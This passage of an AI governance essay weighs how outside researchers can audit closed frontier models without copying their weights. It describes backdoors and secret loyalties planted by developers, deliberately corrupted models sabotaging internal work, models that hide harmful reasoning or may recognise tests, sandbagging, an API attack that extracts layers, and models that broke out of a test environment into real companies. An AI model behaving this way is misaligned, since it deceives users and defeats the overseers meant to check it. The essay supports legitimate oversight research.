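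It is risky to assume that a tool that works on an open model will work on a closed one. In *AuditBench*, the success of the same tools varied greatly between versions of a single base model, depending on the method used to train in the hidden behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of versions and 22.2% for the hardest. A closed model from another company differs in size and design as well as training, and outsiders don't know which group it resembles. The faults in all the altered models also came from narrow, deliberate training, which may leave clearer traces than an accidental fault would.

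Researchers also rely heavily on Meta's Llama 3.3, a December 2024 model that is far less capable than current frontier models. Newer open-weight models are better stand-ins, but the largest, such as Kimi K3, require hardware that few university groups have. Even with that hardware, researchers could miss the most worrying traits if these appear first in closed models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, suddenly improved at solving problems without written steps, and researchers looking for the internal causes would need a model that has this ability.

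Outsiders can't answer questions about a particular model by studying a stand-in. Research on Llama can show that a model could hide an objective, and perhaps how to find it, but only someone with access to Mythos 5.2 can check whether that model has one.

### When the developer is the danger

The discussion so far has assumed an honest developer that might overlook a fault, but a dishonest one could introduce a fault deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a model's confidentiality (keeping it secret) from its integrity (keeping it free of secret or unauthorised changes). Even if no spy can steal a company's weights, one of its own executives could have them altered.

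Banerjee and Aarne describe several ways of turning a model against its users. It could have a general political bias, which ordinary tests should detect fairly easily. It could have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when a particular phrase appears. Or it could have a secret loyalty, and work towards someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models weren't yet capable of the most sophisticated secret loyalties but might be soon. Planting a basic backdoor takes little effort. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

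An employee has already tampered with a chatbot, though crudely. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, after Grok had begun bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed almost at once, without needing the weights, because the behaviour was so conspicuous.

Users would be much less likely to notice a subtle change. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to favour a particular person or group only under certain conditions. Even when auditors knew what condition activated the loyalty, five techniques that rely on outputs never detected it unless the auditors also knew whom the model favoured. Even then, the loyal models were hard to tell from ordinary ones, because some ordinary models also gave answers that looked loyal.

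People who train a hidden loyalty into a model can choose where it appears. In an experiment by Anthropic's alignment researchers, three deliberately corrupted models sabotaged the company's internal work, for example by deleting data, but generally behaved normally elsewhere. An outsider who tested such a model as a customer would probably see nothing wrong. A dishonest developer could instead make a model behave well for employees and auditors but misbehave elsewhere.

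Company leaders could misuse a model that has no hidden fault by using it openly within a small circle before release, with fewer safeguards than customers get. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to an institution's head, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful models. Weight security does nothing to end that exclusive access, and makes it more valuable by keeping rivals from copying the model.

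Two-party approval and records that nobody can edit make it harder for a lone employee, whether a spy or a disgruntled engineer, to change a model in secret. They help much less against the people who appoint the approvers and decide which records to keep. A developer that can update every running copy within hours can correct mistakes quickly, but a dishonest developer could use the same ability to change the model without its users finding out. Users of an open-weight model can at least keep the version they have tested.

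Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Once models can automate research in key fields, the policy recommends that developers restrict insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged technical staff, to stop them from getting around an internal usage policy or using the less restricted tools that employees have. It also recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that nobody has deliberately trained a model to have dangerous goals.

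Like Anthropic's call for SL4, these are recommendations for the whole industry, not promises. Anthropic does plan to have AI search its central development records for concerning behaviour by people or models, and at least one disinterested outside expert is supposed to review its published findings. The records are most useful for monitoring staff below the top leadership, since a chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model could also try to tamper with the records or the AI that reads them. An outside reviewer would be harder to control, but could miss a model's secret loyalty without close access to the model and its training records.

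## Can outsiders study a model closely without being able to copy it?

An outside researcher can examine a model's inner workings without having its weights if the developer's machines do the computing. The researcher specifies what to measure or change, and the developer's server runs those instructions on the model and returns only the results.

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to a controlled way of using a model that prevents the user from misusing, altering or reproducing it. Every hosted chatbot is a simple example. Shevlane also wanted interfaces for safety researchers, but left open whether these interfaces should show individual neurons or only the activity of whole layers.

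Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked researchers what access they needed. Some of their 12 interviewees had dropped projects because of limited access, especially projects on behaviour that only the largest models show. None of the alignment papers they surveyed had used an API, because the researchers worked on their own organisation's models or on open ones. Research on a model's internals needed the most access, and one interviewee thought it would take "everything", including full access to the code.

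Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" offering:

- the probability of each possible next token
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size
- information about a model's size, training and data
- versions that stay available after newer ones appear.

Keeping a model version stable for outside researchers is hard to combine with developer control. A developer that patches or withdraws a flawed model also ends every outside experiment on it. It could keep the old version running for approved researchers, but would then have to guard that version too.

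### Sending the experiment to the model

Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether anyone could study a model's internals without seeing its weights. One thought a researcher could map where in a model a computation happens without learning the weights' exact values. Another expected any tool that allowed this to reveal much of the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's parts.

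OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, proposed a way to do this:

1. The developer gives the researcher a mock version of the system, with fake contents.
2. The researcher writes and debugs the audit code on the mock version.
3. The developer checks the code and runs it on the real system.
4. The researcher receives the results.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US service at Northeastern University, already runs experiments remotely. A researcher writes code that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service runs it on a shared copy of the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. However, the service hosts open-weight models and exists to spare universities the cost of the hardware. It shows that remote experiments work, but not that they keep weights secure, because the weights it hosts are already public.

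Progress on closed models has been slower. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended a programme run by an independent intermediary, so that developers would not decide alone who could study their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (May 2026) found that there was still no shared international standard for giving outsiders access. Some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

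### Why the analysis has to run beside the model

A researcher who wants to analyse activations on their own hardware would need to export a very large amount of data. In an illustrative model with 120 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the activations would take up 120 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.9 MB, per token. A million tokens would produce about 3.9 TB, nearly four times the size of a 1 TB weight file.

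An egress limit that let this much data through would also let the weights through. RAND suggested a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher for some research systems, which would be enough to export the full activations for about 254 tokens, or 190 words. Researchers therefore have to run the analysis inside the developer's systems and export only summaries.

| What the researcher exports for a million tokens | Size | Time under a quota of 1 GB a month |
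|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 120 layers | 3.9 TB | About 330 years |
| Activations from one layer | 33 GB | Nearly three years |
| The 100 most active features in one layer, at six bytes each | 600 MB | Less than a month |
| One probe score per token | 2 MB | Less than a month |

A summary is useful only if the researcher knows what to summarise. The scores from a probe trained to detect deception, for example, are easy to export. But a researcher who does not yet know what is wrong with a model may need to browse the raw activations, notice something odd and try again.

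Tools researchers build can also be too large to take off the developer's servers. A sparse autoencoder with a million features for one layer of this model would take up about 66 GB, which would use five and a half years of quota. The researcher would have to leave it on the servers and depend on the developer for continued access.

### Fine-tuning without holding the file

Outsiders have made important discoveries about closed models by fine-tuning them remotely. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's servers, so the researchers never held the weights.

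They also couldn't look inside GPT-4o to find out why narrow training had such broad effects, so outsiders could study the causes only in open-weight models. OpenAI's own researchers later traced the behaviour to particular internal features of GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning is also one of the easier kinds of access to provide, because the developer can put the altered model on a separate server, end access after a few weeks and then delete the model. Even brief access could be informative, since training on one correct answer restored the hidden abilities in UK AISI's sandbagging experiment.

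The main risk is misuse, because a researcher who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and anyone who steals the researcher's password can use the retrained model. Hurel and colleagues considered permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and they recommended fine-tuning in an isolated environment.

### Hardware that keeps both sides' secrets

Auditors also have reasons to keep their tests secret. A government's test questions about biological weapons may be dangerous to share, and a developer that sees any test in advance could train its model to pass. Confidential computing can protect both the weights and the test. The developer loads encrypted weights into protected hardware, and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The hardware runs only a program that both have approved and releases only the result they agreed on.

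OpenMined tried this in a 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic on one of Nvidia's protected chips. They used GPT-2, a small public model, and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The pilot tested the procedure but could not show how well it would work on a model spread across many chips.

The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 saw this as work still to be done. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among possible security improvements, while confidential computing ranked fourth.

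Interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers, is especially hard to fit into protected hardware. The designers of the SL5 standard list among their *Open Questions* whether hardware can reliably verify that only approved sequences of operations run during this research. Verification is difficult because a researcher may write a new program every hour. The designers also haven't decided how tightly to cap outgoing data, so it isn't yet known how large a summary a researcher at SL5 could export.

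### Government testing before release

Governments can test unreleased models without a developer's money. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Developers have given its testers versions with reduced safeguards that ordinary customers can't use, such as Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. The testers also received Mythos 5.2 before its release.

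This access is broad, but most of the published tests rely on what models write and do. Such tests work well for measuring whether a model can break into a network, but are less able to show whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. UK AISI and Anthropic could not settle that question about the newer Claude models.

Governments can also change what their testers look for, and may be more interested in a model's military uses than in whether it flatters its users. CAISI negotiated voluntary testing agreements with American developers, but in 2025 the US government directed it to focus on national security risks, including hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems.

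The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators a firmer claim to access. Developers that sign it promise evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define what access is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator could both accept it and still disagree about whether the evaluator may read the model's activations.

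### What METR saw in Anthropic's reports

An outside reviewer can also examine the evidence behind a developer's safety claims. METR first did this for Anthropic in 2025, when it reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR received the unredacted report, along with a draft review by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in safety arguments. It also received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

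Anthropic (2025) admitted in its public report that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which made that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing the model. Anthropic gave METR further details in private. It also redacted passages that could help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, but let METR read them and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

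METR had similar access in early 2026. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). For the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR read five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026).

In a separate pilot, METR studied models as well as documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

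Later reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

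### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working with much the same access as its own employees. The aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement suits open-ended work because the evaluators can follow an unexpected lead without asking the company to export new data.

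Anthropic gave up its right to veto what the team publishes. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on extensive private data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covered much more than the categories it had announced. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and published a table of the important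 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reason to protect research techniques rather than weights. A developer could publish the redacted evidence and still keep its weights fully secure, so weight security explains only part of the secrecy that outsiders face.

The private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report gave readers a different impression from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the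 company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who chooses the reviewer

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic selects outside reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but they can't disclose secrets such as a model's architecture, cost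 or size.

Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that public readers can't judge its conclusions. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

A model can count as highly capable if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. The difference between 1.97 and 2 times the earlier pace may matter a great deal, because Anthropic's own estimate helps determine whether it has to let anyone check that estimate. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

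Before the new access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges also objected to the comparison Anthropic's chief executive made with supervisors inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't send its supervisor away.

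The objection about authority is convincing, since METR can't compel Anthropic to show it anything or to act on what it finds. The November publications are some evidence against the suspicion that METR would approve whatever it saw, because METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. But a reviewer that depends on continued access may still choose its disagreements carefully.

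### What rich answers can give away

Even an interface that never returns weights can reveal some of them. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues stole one layer from each of several OpenAI models through the public API. Their attack partly answered how different levels of access affect the risk of theft, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) later listed as an unsolved research question.

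The last step of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,048 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects a few more than 2,048 complete sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the list and reconstruct the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

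OpenAI's API let customers raise the score of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Although it did not return complete sets of scores, this access let the researchers recover them a few at a time. They extracted the final layer of two small models for less than $20, and estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Most of the weights remained secret. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported. This made the attack harder, but it also restricted a kind of access that Bucknall and Trager had recommended for research five months earlier.

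Access to activations could leak much more. If a tool returned the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication in the illustrative model, a researcher could solve for the whole matrix from 16,384 suitable tokens, or about 12,000 words. They would have to export about 1.1 GB to recover a 0.5 GB matrix, so a tight egress limit would slow this theft too. Adding noise to the results or returning only summaries would also help, but would make the data somewhat less useful for research.

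Hurel and colleagues tried to answer Reuel and colleagues' question more fully, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated the risk of model theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals and medium when they can only send queries, since queries allow distillation. The ratings are rough judgements, and Google supported the project. The most useful finding may be that stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit increase the risk at every level of access. Developers can cheaply reduce both problems with physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

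### When the outside test is the problem

Outside testers can also cause harm by mistake. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after models broke into real companies from a partner's wrongly connected test environment. In August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had resumed the tests once its partners agreed to new practices. Partners should keep the model's API keys outside the test environment and let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, which may be false.

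Anthropic could stop the tests because its partner could access the model only through an API. A developer could use the same power to suspend independent testing for a worse reason, such as an embarrassing result.

### Choosing between the arrangements

The ratings below are approximate and assume that the developer runs each arrangement competently.

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Risk of weight theft | Cost | Independence from the developer |
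|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote research tools | Can include reading and changing activations | Low to medium, rising with the detail of the results | High to build, low per study | Medium, since the developer controls the tool |
| Work on the premises | Potentially almost everything employees see | Low if nobody can export the weights | High in staff time and vetting | Low to medium, since the developer can end it |
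| Protected hardware | Potentially full, within approved programs | Low if the hardware is secure | High, and the technology is immature | High |
| Temporary fine-tuning | Retraining and outputs | Low, though distillation is possible | Low | Medium |
| Government testing | Mostly outputs, often with fewer safeguards | Low | Medium, paid by taxpayers | High financially, but often dependent on voluntary access |
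| Review of internal reports | Documents, data and answers from staff | Very low | Low | Low to medium, since the developer selects much of the evidence |
| A full copy of the weights | Complete for the model itself | Very high | High for the researcher, low for the developer | Very high |

A developer can combine several of these forms of access. Fine-tuning could reveal a hidden ability, and evaluators on the premises could then look for its cause. The best combination also depends on the number of researchers, since a developer's office can hold six people but not hundreds of university groups. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as warning that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

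Researchers still need access to the full weights to answer some alignment questions, such as whether a model has a hidden trigger or whether a particular internal feature causes a behaviour. They may also need to compare every weight before and after a round of training to learn what it changed. With flexible enough tools, they could do all of this on the developer's machines without having their own copy of the weights.

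Having a copy of the weights matters more when outsiders can't trust the developer. A company that had planted a secret loyalty in its model could connect the auditors' tools to a clean model, or falsify the results. Auditors with their own copy could run any test without revealing what they suspected, but they would still need to know that customers were using the same model. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Protected hardware could then prove that the public service was running the file with that fingerprint. If auditors had the same proof for their research tools, they would no longer need their own copy.
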